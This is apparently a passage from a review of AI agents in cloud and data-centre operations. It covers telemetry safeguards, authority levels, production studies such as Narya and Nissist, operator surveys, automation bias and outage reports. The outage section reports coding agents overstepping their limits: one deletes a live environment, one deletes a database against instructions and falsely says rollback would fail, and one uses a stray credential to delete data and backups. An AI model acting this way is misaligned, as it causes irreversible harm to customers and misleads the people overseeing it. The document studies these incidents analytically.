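The test takes time, but so does a needless restart. If a restart takes two minutes, restarting a healthy service makes 850 × 120 = 102,000 requests fail. Waiting 30 seconds for a test during a real outage costs 850 × 30 = 25,500. If *p* is the probability of an outage, testing first is better when

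25,500·*p* < 102,000·(1 − *p*)

that is, when *p* is below 80%. At the initial 10%, the agent should clearly test before it restarts anything. After a failed test, another 30-second check would no longer be worth the wait, but the agent would still have to work out whether a restart is the right repair.

A successful test does not rule out a partial outage. The test payment may go through while customers of one mobile network cannot pay.

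### Keeping telemetry available and trustworthy

No single safeguard covers all of these failures, and each has a cost:

| Safeguard | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network path for monitoring and emergency access | Extra equipment, and another entrance to secure | Failures of a shared power supply or login system |
| Independent sensors | Purchase, calibration and a rule for disagreements | Errors common to all the sensors |
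| Limit on the age of data | False alarms when data are merely slow | New readings that are wrong, as from a stuck sensor |
| Limit on the load from collectors | Less detail during a surge, when it may be most useful | Load of a kind that nobody measured |
| Provenance records | Storage and processing | Data that were false from the start |
| Labels in place of outsiders' text | Setup for each service, and updates when its logs change | Overlooked fields and other routes of attack |
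| Automatic loss of write access | No repairs by the agent while telemetry is unreliable | Sources that are wrong in the same way |

A load limit has to apply to the whole cluster, because under a per-machine limit the total load still grows with the number of machines.

Provenance is a record of where and when a reading originated and what software changed it on the way. Keeping full copies is expensive, so *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends storing identifiers and hashes, with pointers to the original data. A hash is a short code computed from the data, so if the data later changes, the hash will no longer match. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) suggests detecting lost or altered data by comparing the number of events a program sent with the number the monitoring system received. It also advises checking whether a single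 source accounts for most of the reported failures.

Data can also go out of date if the system changes while an agent is investigating. *Causely* (2026), a paper from a company that sells software for this problem, warns that the agent's conclusions then rest on old evidence. The agent should therefore repeat its most important readings just before it acts.

Bilal and colleagues want every write action to pass checks that the agent cannot bypass, and reliable telemetry can be one of them. A simple rule allows the agent to write at time *t* only if

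*t* − *t*ᵢ ≤ *D*ᵢ for every required reading *i*, and |*r*₁ − *r*₂| ≤ ε

where *t*ᵢ is the time of the reading, *D*ᵢ its maximum age, *r*₁ and *r*₂ are independent measurements of the same quantity, and ε is the largest difference allowed. If the payment service's collector reports 0 requests a second and the equipment that routes traffic to the service reports 850, the agent drops to read-only authority until someone resolves the conflict. The maximum age depends on how fast the system can change. One minute may be reasonable for a payment service, but a liquid-cooled rack can overheat in about that time.

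Under this rule, the agent cannot make repairs during outages that also damage monitoring, and these may be among the worst outages. An attacker who can make two measurements disagree could also use the rule to disable the agent. Staff therefore need a manual procedure they have practised, and emergency controls, such as the one that starts a spare cooling pump, must keep working when the agent loses write access.

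## Production records and operator surveys

Tests with chosen faults and altered telemetry do not show how an agent performs in natural failures that affect real customers. Production records can help show this, but most come from the company that built the system. Operator surveys instead cover what staff would let an AI system do.

### What published systems may do

For their audit, Zhao and colleagues searched six collections of computing research, finishing in August 2026. They accepted peer-reviewed papers and preprints that described a reproducible method or an industrial system in enough detail, and rejected claims made only in marketing. They included a language-model system only if it had also been tested on a task that showed its level of authority. They graded each system on the strongest behaviour its developers had tested, regardless of the autonomy its designers intended. If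 a system had been tested at two adjacent levels, they assigned it the higher one.

Of the 22 systems, 14 only advise, six investigate without write access, and two act alone within limits. A count of the audit's entries shows how many at each level have evidence from a deployment or user study (E3) or from a controlled comparison in production (E4):

| Authority level | Systems | With E3 evidence | With E4 evidence |
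|---|---|---|---|
| L1: copilot | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| L2: read-only investigator | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| L3: supervised operator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L4: bounded closed loop | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues find that there is less evidence at higher levels of authority. This is true of the total amount, since there are far fewer systems at L4 than at L1. But at every level with any systems, about half have E3 evidence, and two systems are too few to establish a trend. The lack of E4 evidence matters most at L4, because when a system only advises, an engineer can catch its mistakes before they do harm.

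The audit covers published research, so it does not show what share of agents in commercial use have write access. It also includes twelve systems that diagnose faults but only four that deal with mitigation, and two of those four leave every change to a person.

### Narya's predictions and permitted actions

The best production evidence comes from Narya, an older system that does not use a language model. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes the system, which began running in Microsoft's Azure cloud in June 2019. Azure's customers rent virtual machines (VMs), which are computers simulated in software. Many VMs share one physical machine, called a node, and they all stop if the node fails.

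Levy and colleagues give an example of what Narya is meant to prevent. On the evening of 14 March, a model predicted a 70% chance that one node would fail, but nobody acted on the warning. The node crashed 31 hours later with 17 VMs on it, including one added after the warning. Azure's ordinary recovery software first tried to restart the node and then recreated the VMs elsewhere, which took 74 minutes in all.

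Narya predicts such failures using 51 rules written by engineers and a machine-learning model. One rule flags a node whose processor reports an internal error twice in 30 days. The model scores the nodes every hour, using more than 2,000 features that engineers derived from over 100 streams of measurements. It predicts failures up to seven days ahead, because failing nodes looked much like healthy ones more than seven days before they failed.

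The machine-learning model Narya caught about 51% of the failures it was meant to predict, with a median warning of 2.4 days. About 79% of its flags were correct. The rest, about one in five, were false alarms, so the response to a flag had to do little harm to a healthy node.

| Action | What happens to customers' VMs |
|---|---|
| No action | They stay on the node, which gives a baseline for comparison |
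| Avoid | New VMs go to other nodes if possible |
| Block | No new VMs start on the node |
| Live migration | Running VMs move to another node with a brief pause, though some VMs cannot move this way |
| Soft reboot | The node reloads its operating system and the VMs pause briefly |
| Service healing | The controller disconnects the VMs and moves them to healthy nodes, which interrupts them |
| Human investigation | The node shuts down and goes to technicians for diagnosis |

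Narya can choose only among sequences of these actions that engineers defined in advance. In one sequence, it blocks new VMs, migrates as many existing ones as it can, moves the rest by service healing after seven days and sends the node for diagnosis. Azure previously used much the same sequence for every predicted failure.

Other limits protect the rest of the cloud. Narya may block only a limited number of nodes in a cluster at a time under the same rule, so a faulty rule cannot remove most of the cluster's capacity. For a given type of failure, engineers can forbid an action or set the minimum and maximum probability that Narya chooses it. If the software that learns which action works best has too little data or does not respond, Narya uses fixed probabilities instead.

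### How Narya's experiments measured the effect

Narya's designers measured success by the annual interruption rate:

AIR = (VM interruptions / total VM running time in days) × 365 × 100

The annual interruption rate is the number of interruptions per 100 VMs running for a year. For example, ten interruptions in 36,500 VM-days give a rate of 10. Levy and colleagues preferred it to availability because long outages had become rare on Azure, and because a customer's database can take a long time to recover from even a short interruption.

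Each experiment covered one type of predicted failure. When Narya flagged a node, it hashed the node's identity together with the experiment's name and used the result to assign the node one of the permitted actions. This works like a random draw, except that a node flagged twice gets the same action both times. Otherwise, a node with a failing disk could count towards the results of two actions, and the effects of the first would distort the result for the second.

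The observation period started when Narya chose an action, even if the action began later. If a migration was due to start two days after the decision and the node crashed on the first day, a count that started with the migration would miss the crash but would include the same crash on a node assigned to "no action". Medical trials avoid the same bias by analysing patients in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they received the treatment. Narya also counted interruptions on the nodes that received migrated VMs, so moving interruptions to another node did not count as preventing them.

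In March 2020, nine experiments together cut interruptions by 26.2% compared with the old fixed strategy. Always choosing the action that turned out best would have cut them by 35.4%. Both percentages count only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targets, and Microsoft keeps the underlying rates confidential. If those failures caused 20 of every 100 interruptions on Azure, a 26.2% cut would prevent about five of the 100.

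These experiments support a causal claim because actions were assigned to nodes at random. Nodes in the two groups should have been equally old and equally busy on average, and a software update would have affected both. A before-and-after comparison lacks this protection, as the early figures for Google's cooling system illustrate.

The result still has weaknesses. Experiments normally ended once the difference between actions was statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate the winning action's advantage. The headline figure comes from just one of the 15 months Narya had been in production when the paper appeared. Monthly savings mostly ranged from 20% to 40%.

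Narya's advantage over the old strategy jumped in July 2020, when a firmware update made one prediction rule flag many healthy nodes. The old strategy would have handled those false alarms badly. Levy and colleagues corrected the figure because engineers would probably have repaired the old strategy if Azure had still been using it. Any long comparison with a retired procedure has this problem, since nobody updates the procedure.

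### What the individual experiments found

Engineers' expectations were often wrong. For one disk-controller error, blocking the affected nodes and migrating their VMs at first brought no significant benefit, because many disks failed before the VMs could move. The approach had seemed certain to help because 85% of affected nodes had failed within a week. Testing took 140 days to establish a saving of about 28%. Engineers then tried soft reboots for the same error, and all 51 attempts failed because the nodes did not meet the conditions for a soft reboot.

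Another experiment concerned an error in a disk cache. Half the flagged nodes followed the old sequence. Narya returned the other half to normal use after the blocking period instead of sending them for diagnosis. Interruptions of this type fell by 25.2% during the experiment and by 50.3% once all the nodes followed the new sequence. The reduction almost exactly doubled, as one would expect when twice as many nodes get the better action.

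The best action can also change over time. For nodes with slow disk responses, doing nothing looked slightly better than blocking and migrating until late March 2020, when this reversed. Levy and colleagues never found out why. Narya adapted because it had switched this experiment to a bandit algorithm, which chooses each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. The algorithm keeps trying the apparently worse action on some nodes, so it can detect when that action becomes better.

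Microsoft's later system, which began operating in 2024, combines prediction, mitigation and repair. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* reports that Microsoft reduced reboots by a further 36% or more. This figure is self-reported, and it is weaker evidence than Narya's unless Microsoft also assigned nodes at random.

Narya's method suits problems that affect many similar machines and have results that are easy to count within weeks. An agent that repairs a payment service has only one service to work on. Its operator could instead assign incidents at random to the agent or an engineer, but that would take a long time. Suppose engineers make 1% of incidents much worse. To check whether the agent does so twice as often, a standard test would need about 2,300 incidents in each group, which would take more than 90 years to collect at 50 incidents a year.

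### Deployed advisers and the Nissist study

The evidence for deployed advisory tools is weaker than the evidence for Narya. Only the data collector in RCACopilot ran in production, and the tool's developers tested its diagnoses on a year of past incidents. SCELM, which assesses software changes, ran for eleven months. Neither tool can change a service, and neither tool's record includes a comparison of outages with and without it.

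FLASH is a read-only investigator. Its developers tested it on 250 production incidents and also report a deployment. The test replaced real tool results with prepared outputs, so it can measure how FLASH reasons about genuine incidents but not how it handles a query that times out or returns too much data.

Nissist, which Zhao and colleagues place at L4, contrasts most clearly with Narya. It turns Microsoft's troubleshooting guides into small linked steps (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024). A language model selects the next step based on the result of the previous one. Software executes the step if a suitable function exists, and otherwise an engineer does.

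In the user study, 20 on-call engineers, some of them new to the job, each worked through five incidents. They handled some with Nissist and others by hand, and each incident had equal numbers of both. An and colleagues divided the incidents into simple and hard ones:

| Measure | Simple incidents | Hard incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved without human intervention | 77.19% | 52.63% |
| Steps that needed a person | 11.28% | 15.79% |
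| Average number of turns | 2.56 | 5.74 |
| Reduction in time to mitigate | 98.93% | 94.85% |

A simple incident that took an engineer an hour by hand would take about 39 seconds with Nissist. Such a large saving is plausible for these five incidents because software can quickly carry out steps written down in a guide. The saving does not extend to incidents that no guide covers.

The reported success rate of 77.19% is hard to reconcile with the study's design. Twenty engineers with five incidents each make 100 attempts, so 50 attempts used Nissist. No whole number of successes in 50 or fewer attempts gives 77.19%. The smallest sample that does is 57 attempts, with 44 successes. It is therefore unclear how many attempts the success rates are based on.

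Nissist's authority level is also debatable. Zhao and colleagues assign it L4 because it executes any supported action without asking. An and colleagues, however, call it semi-automated and say that occasional human intervention is necessary for security. In their worked example, Nissist queries network measurements after two services lose contact, then plans to check whether other clusters have the same problem. Both steps only read data. If the supported actions in the study were mostly queries, L2 would describe the tested behaviour better, and STRATUS would be the only L4 system in the audit.

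An and colleagues also studied about 1,000 serious incidents at Microsoft and found that those with a troubleshooting guide took 60% less time to mitigate. Unlike Narya's result, this does not show that the guides caused the difference, because teams tend to write guides for problems they have seen before, and familiar problems are quicker to fix anyway.

### A report of no critical incidents

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a group of agents that repair network equipment for a large cloud provider, and claims far more authority and success for them than anything in the audit. Malik works on Azure's network. One agent classifies the incident, a second plans the repair, a third carries it out, and a fourth checks the result and triggers a rollback if the check fails. The system gains authority for one category of incident at a time and loses it if failures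 in that category become too frequent.

| Reported result | Missing information |
|---|---|
| Over 90% of well-understood failures resolved without a person | The number of incidents, and the share of all incidents that count as well understood |
| Repair time cut from hours to minutes | Whether engineers and agents handled equally difficult incidents |
| Unnecessary repairs in under 5% of cases, none of which affected customers | The number of cases, and how the operator checked for effects on customers |
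| Rollbacks in a small percentage of attempts | The percentage, and how long each rollback took |
| No critical incidents | What counts as critical, and how many repairs the agents attempted |

The paper gives the length of the deployment only as "multiple months". It also has no control group, so the improvement could partly reflect which incidents the agents received.

The resolution rate depends heavily on which incidents it includes. If well-understood failures made up 40% of all incidents, resolving 90% of them would account for 36% of the total. Engineers would still handle the other 64%, including every unfamiliar incident.

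The value of a record with no critical incidents also depends on the number of repairs it covers. After 300 independent repairs without one, the true incident rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, which is too weak a result to justify trusting the agents with a payment network. After 30,000, the upper limit would be 0.01%, which would be strong evidence for the kinds of repair included.

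Malik's explanation of the result makes it harder to interpret. Under the heading of no critical incidents, Malik writes that potentially harmful actions never reached production without appropriate verification. This means that the checks ran, but a repair can pass every check and still cause an outage if the checks overlook something. Similarly, the finding that no action affected more of the network than predicted is not reassuring if the predictions were very high.

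The paper is good evidence that at least one large provider lets agents change network equipment, and it describes sensible limits on those agents. It is much weaker evidence of how often the agents cause harm. Publishing the numbers of repairs and rollbacks and a definition of "critical" would improve the paper greatly without revealing much about the network.

The same questions apply to commercial products such as AWS DevOps Agent and Azure SRE Agent, neither of which is among the 22 audited systems. The same product may be at L2 in one company and at L4 in another, depending on the access each customer grants. Before enabling such an agent, an operator should list the tools it can call, mark those that change a system and find out which of those need approval. The operator should recheck the list after each update, because a vendor can add a tool or change a default setting. Vendors'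 success rates are self-reported and need the same scrutiny as Malik's.

### What data-centre operators would allow

The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre owners, surveys operators every year. According to FOSS Force (2024), its 2024 survey included a yes-or-no question on whether respondents would trust AI "to make operational decisions in a data center" if it had been "adequately trained with historic data". GIXtools reports that 42% would not, up from 24% in 2022.

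A rise of 18 percentage points is too large to be due to chance in surveys of this size. APMdigest's *Frequency and Severity of Data Center Outages Not Improving in 2024* (2024) reports that 879 end users answered at least one question in the 2024 survey, so fewer may have answered this one. Even with only 600 answers in each year, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points. A change in who responded could still explain part of the rise, because the participants are not a random sample of operators.

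In the two surveys since then, Uptime has used a different question. Respondents chose, from a list, the uses for which they would "allow AI to make operational decisions", again assuming adequate training. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, give the results for both years:

| Use respondents would allow | 2025 (630 answers) | 2026 (613 answers) |
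|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing equipment configuration | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

The 9% who would allow nothing in 2026 cannot be compared with the 42% who answered no in 2024, because an operator might distrust AI with operational decisions in general and still let it sort alarms. In 2026, 9% refused every use on the list, 69% would not let AI control equipment and 84% would not let it change equipment configuration, so a headline about trust depends mainly on which figure the writer quotes.

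Most of the changes between 2025 and 2026 are small enough to be due to chance. The fall from 35% to 31% for controlling equipment is about one and a half times its standard error, and the rise from 14% to 16% for configuration is about equal to its standard error. The share who expected AI to lower the risk of human error fell from 51% to 40%, a change less likely to be due to chance.

Respondents are more cautious about AI systems that would have more authority, and their caution matches how hard the systems' mistakes would be to undo. Most would accept an L0 or L1 system that analyses alarms, but few would accept one that reconfigures electrical equipment. Uptime Institute (2025) reported that most respondents saw software able to control equipment as an unacceptable risk.

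The survey measures opinion, and few respondents have direct experience. Donnellan and colleagues note that few organisations have used AI designed for data centres, and that those with results tend to keep them private. They suggest that many answers reflect reports about consumer chatbots. The question did not specify the type of AI, so a respondent thinking of a chatbot and one thinking of a cooling controller could give opposite answers even if they agreed about both systems.

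On average, more than 90% of respondents were mostly or very confident in the quality of their operational data. An AI controller would rely on the same data, so an operator should check whether that confidence is justified before granting the controller write access.

### How well engineers review an agent's advice

The safety of an L1, L2 or L3 system depends on how well the engineer judges its suggestions. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with too little scrutiny. TechTarget's *Balancing automation with human oversight in AI data centers* calls it one of the most underrated risks in AI-driven operations and recommends a second review for actions with a large effect. This is a practitioner's advice and is not backed by measurements.

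Studies of operations staff have so far concentrated on other questions. The Nissist experiment measured how fast engineers resolved incidents and how often they had to step in, but not how often they noticed a wrong suggestion. In interviews for *AutoTSG* (2022), all ten Microsoft on-call engineers said that automating troubleshooting guides would help. They had resolved an average of 1,852 incidents each, but only a third of the engineers invited agreed to take part, and those who liked the idea may have been more willing to talk. One described having to check by hand which steps in a guide would work for each incident. An engineer who trusts an automated version might stop checking.

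An operator cannot detect automation bias from approval rates alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and engineers approve all the correct ones:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations caught | Wrong recommendations approved | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40 of 50 | 10 | 96% |
| Too trusting | 20 of 50 | 30 | 98% |

The second reviewer lets through three times as many mistakes, but the approval rate rises by only two percentage points, and it would also rise if the agent had improved. A better test is to include a few recommendations known to be wrong in a training exercise and count how many the engineers reject.

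Zhao and colleagues suggest watching for short review times and for approvals given without opening the evidence. They also recommend making engineers view the evidence before they can approve. This requirement would help when the evidence contradicts the recommendation, but not when both come from the same faulty telemetry.

Loss of skill is harder to detect because it may appear only when the agent is unavailable. Zhao and colleagues cite *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people with the tasks it cannot do, while taking away the routine practice that prepared them for those tasks. She was writing about industrial control, where operators may watch a stable process for long periods. On-call engineers also change software and investigate new faults, which may preserve some of their skill, so the amount of skill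 industrial operators lose would not be a reliable estimate for them.

The loss of practice could still be large. An engineer who used to handle 50 incidents a year would handle five if an agent resolved 90% of them. Those five would also be the ones the agent could not solve, so the engineer would face harder problems with less practice. Zhao and colleagues call for studies that measure bias and expertise directly. They describe the Nissist experiment, despite its limits, as unusual in involving engineers at all.

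Malik sees a benefit in the same shift, because written playbooks preserve knowledge that only a few senior engineers had, and engineers can spend their time on new problems. But the agents' playbooks come from watching engineers resolve incidents. If engineers stop doing routine repairs, the system will have fewer new examples to learn from when the equipment changes, and fewer people would notice that a playbook is out of date.

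## Reports of outages

Outage reports describe failures, including some that no tester had thought to inject, whereas production records mostly cover systems that worked. The most detailed reports are post-mortems, in which an operator explains what went wrong and what it will change. Only a few public reports concern an AI agent, and most of those rely on accounts from unnamed employees or a single customer. Failures of ordinary automation are better documented, and an agent with write access to the same systems could make the same mistakes.

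### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer

Kiro is an AI coding tool that Amazon sells and uses. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, these people said that engineers had let Kiro change a live system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours.

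In a published rebuttal, Amazon confirmed an interruption to AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, but attributed it to user error.

| Point | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Deleted and recreated the environment | Its rebuttal does not say |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Why it was possible | Kiro had the operator's permissions, and the engineer needed no second approval | The engineer's role had broader permissions than expected |
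| Effect | A system that customers use was down | One service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| A second AI-related outage | Yes, involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer | Not at AWS |

On the last point, an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December outage are largely compatible. The engineer's permissions explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. Amazon says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action. The same permissions would have allowed that, but an engineer might have chosen a less drastic repair. Rebuilding an environment from its written description is a normal way to fix a test system, but a person might have hesitated to do it to a live one.

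By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before each action, which would give it L3 authority. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without intervention. If so, Kiro acted as independently as an L4 system, but apparently without the required limits. L4 systems may take only reversible actions that people have approved in advance, and deleting a live environment is unlikely to be one of them.

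AWS has since trained staff and now requires peer review for production access. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A colleague could approve an engineer's access once, and an agent using that access could then issue hundreds of commands that nobody reviewed. AWS wrote an internal report on the outage but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

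In March 2026, the dispute spread to Amazon's retail business, which called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages on its shopping site. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* linked some of them to AI tools. Amazon replied that only one incident involved an AI tool, and that an engineer had followed wrong advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal page. By Amazon's account, a system with only L1 authority contributed to an outage because a person acted on its advice. Several Amazon engineers told the newspaper that urgent incidents had also risen because job cuts had left fewer people to run the systems.

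### Two deleted databases

Two smaller cases became public because the customers described them online. Both involved coding agents with access to live data, not agents that a data-centre operator had deployed.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a company that hosts such projects. He said the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible. The company then began separating development databases from those used by live applications.

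Lemkin also said the agent had told him a rollback would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. An operator who believed such a message might skip the quickest repair, so staff should check an agent's claims about recovery against the backups.

PocketOS makes software for car-rental firms. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent working on a routine task had found a credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database with a single command to its hosting provider, Railway. The command also deleted the backups, which were stored in the same place. Railway later recovered the data.

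Lemkin's instructions and the way Crane's agent found the credential are known mainly from the customers' own accounts. Both men published explanations that the agents had written after the deletions, and these read like confessions. A language model composes such an explanation when asked, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted, and the log of commands is much better.

### An empty address record at AWS

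On 19 October 2025, ordinary automation caused a much larger outage at AWS. Programs find one another through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a service's name into network addresses. AWS automates the management of DNS records for DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services depend on.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* describes two kinds of program. A planner monitors the machines that distribute DynamoDB's traffic and writes plans for how much each should receive. Three enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, apply the plans to DNS. With three enactors, DNS updates can continue if one fails, but two can also work on the same record at once.

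AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the company's own account, in which the failure happened in four steps:

1. An enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but was then unusually slow to apply it.
2. A second enactor applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The slow enactor replaced the newer plan with its own, which was by now out of date.
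4. The second enactor deleted that plan as old, which removed every address for DynamoDB in the region.

Each enactor followed its rules. The first one's check was correct when it ran, but out of date by the time the enactor acted. An agent that reads a setting, spends a minute reasoning and then changes the setting can make the same mistake. A safe system has to make the check and the change in one step that no other program can interrupt.

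The automation could not repair the empty record, so engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, over two and a half hours after the failure began at 11:48 p.m. Customers' programs could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40 a.m., but the whole event lasted until 2:20 that afternoon.

Secondary failures accounted for most of that time. InfoQ (2025) lists several services that depended on DynamoDB, including the one that starts new virtual machines. The software that tracks the physical servers for those machines had lost contact with many of the servers. When DynamoDB returned, the software tried to reconnect to all of them at once and could not keep up. *AWS DynamoDB US-East-1 Outage Explained* (Bellew, 2025) dates the software's recovery to 5:28 a.m., after engineers had restarted parts of it.

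Next, the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, began testing new machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. The load balancers repeatedly removed healthy machines and put them back until engineers switched off automatic removal. An agent that removes too many servers poses a similar hazard, and AWS chose a similar remedy, limiting how much capacity one load balancer may remove. AWS also disabled the planner and enactors until it could fix the timing fault, as The Friday Deploy's *Demystifying the postmortem from Monday's AWS outage* notes.

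### A blank value at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries internet traffic for other organisations, some of which bring their own network addresses. Cloudflare announces these addresses to the rest of the internet in blocks called prefixes. If it withdraws a prefix, other networks no longer have a route to the addresses in it.

Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reports that in February 2026 a scheduled clean-up job meant to remove unused prefixes treated an empty value as an instruction to remove all prefixes. The job withdrew about 1,100 prefixes, roughly a quarter of those that customers had brought, before engineers reversed the change. Full recovery took about six hours.

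The job had permission to delete prefixes without asking anyone, which is reasonable for a routine task that removes a few at a time, but it had no limit on the number. The total was about 4,400 prefixes, of which 1,100 is a quarter, so a rule that stopped the job at 1% would have halted it after about 44. Such a rule works whether the mistake comes from a blank value, a software bug or an agent's bad reasoning. Cloudflare's promised fixes include better monitoring for unusually widespread changes and a redesigned rollback.

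Customers had trouble diagnosing the outage because their own systems were healthy and their connections timed out. Haranas cites the monitoring company ThousandEyes, which said many might not have recognised Cloudflare as the source. An operations agent at one of these customers would have had the same difficulty, and any repair it made to the customer's own servers would not have helped and could have caused further problems.

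### A voltage reading in the wrong place

Google's London outage began in the facility plant. Just after 7 a.m. on 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault outside the data centre cut one of its two electricity feeds. The generators should then have started automatically.

Google Cloud's incident report attributes the failure to the programmable logic controller that decides when to start the generators. The controller's voltage inputs were connected on the utility's side of an isolated breaker, where they can register normal grid voltage even when no power passes the breaker. Its program did not also check the breakers' positions. The generators received no start signal, and the servers ran on battery power until it ran out.

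In hazard analysis, this is a "not given" unsafe control action, a type that limits on permissions cannot prevent. The missing check was a second measurement, either of the breaker's position or of the voltage on the data centre's side. An AI system that received only the original reading would have been misled in the same way, but one that also received data showing that the batteries were draining might have called an engineer.

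The fault affected one of the three zones in Google's London region. At the online bank Revolut, customers could not pay by card, withdraw cash or make transfers for several hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. Some customers of HSBC and the Lloyds group also had problems, and remote court hearings lost their video system. ITPro reports that the outage lasted roughly eight hours, while Haranas reports about six.

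Google Cloud (2026) traces a Dutch outage in July 2026 to an even smaller electrical event, a voltage drop lasting three milliseconds, after which a protective breaker operated and the cooling failed. The outage interrupted three services for almost 15 hours. The voltage drop was over long before any person or agent could have responded, so only the equipment's own settings could have kept the cooling running.

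AWS also had a cooling failure in Northern Virginia in May 2026. CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’* reports that overheating led to a loss of power, but AWS did not say in its statement what the control software did. AWS's list of post-event summaries still had no entry for the failure that July. There is therefore no basis for counting the failure as evidence for or against automated cooling.

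### Traffic moved onto failing servers at Microsoft

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, lost access to their mailboxes for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that connect users to the service. The defect made servers stop responding under heavy load.

A fix written specifically for these gateways introduced the defect in July. Microsoft released the fix gradually over several weeks and saw no problems for more than three months. The defect was worse on machines with more processor cores, and Microsoft's load tests missed it because they mostly used weaker machines with fewer cores, as ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) explains. OpenAI's telemetry outage in December 2024 had also begun with a change that passed its tests at a smaller scale.

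Two events then increased the load. About 15 hours before the outage, a routine switch between systems moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, to the same gateways. Nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity was also out of service, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual, not counting the Teams traffic. Microsoft says there was enough spare capacity for this, and that the service would have handled the load without the defect.

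At the peak of the North American working day, some servers stopped responding, and software automatically sent their traffic to the others. This overloaded the healthy servers and triggered the same defect in them, although rerouting is normally a good fix. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. With 80% down, sending all the original traffic to the remaining 20% would have given each server five times its normal load. A mechanism meant to contain the failure within one part of the network did not work, so the outage became global.

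Recovery was slow for two reasons. Servers that came back failed again under the backlog of requests, and Microsoft's rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update, install it on groups of servers and bring traffic back gradually. Nobody lost any email, because messages waited in queues. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) says Microsoft now plans smaller failure zones and a new way of distributing traffic.

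A canary release reveals a fault only if it runs under the conditions that trigger the fault. Three months without trouble would have convinced most engineers, and probably an agent, that the July fix was safe. Microsoft's explanation for the missing capacity also changed slightly during the investigation, from an unrelated issue the previous day to planned maintenance in the final report.

### Whether faster patching caused the November outages

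Microsoft's failure was the first of several within a week. On 13 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, United Airlines and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had disruptions. US officials ruled out a coordinated attack. Their explanation was that organisations were installing security patches faster than before because AI was finding more flaws.

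Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 17 November that companies were patching on a much larger scale than before (Deutscher, *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, 2026). The next day, he told Congress that the outages were separate and associated with "maintenance and technical changes" (The Korea Times, *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated*, 2026). By 22 November, he was speaking in an interview about upgrades to old infrastructure in general (Townhall, *Top Intel Official Reveals Real Reason Behind Recent Tech Outages*, 2026). This broader explanation fits more of the outages but has less to do with AI.

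The evidence varies from case to case:

| Organisation | Cause given in public | Evidence of a link to patching AI-found flaws |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | Patching of PHP, a programming language for websites | Clayton's statement, which unnamed sources supported |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware | A senator's office and unnamed sources |
| Microsoft | A defect, reduced capacity and extra traffic | None, and Microsoft denies any connection with AI |
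| FAA | New routers that flooded the network with data | None |
| Apple | An internal update | None |

The NSA case is the strongest, but The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026) cites a report that nobody had established whether AI or people found the flaw. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) says researchers discovered it with heavy AI assistance. AI systems certainly helped to find a group of serious PHP flaws in October, as IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports, and the US cybersecurity agency had told organisations to fix them or take the affected systems offline.

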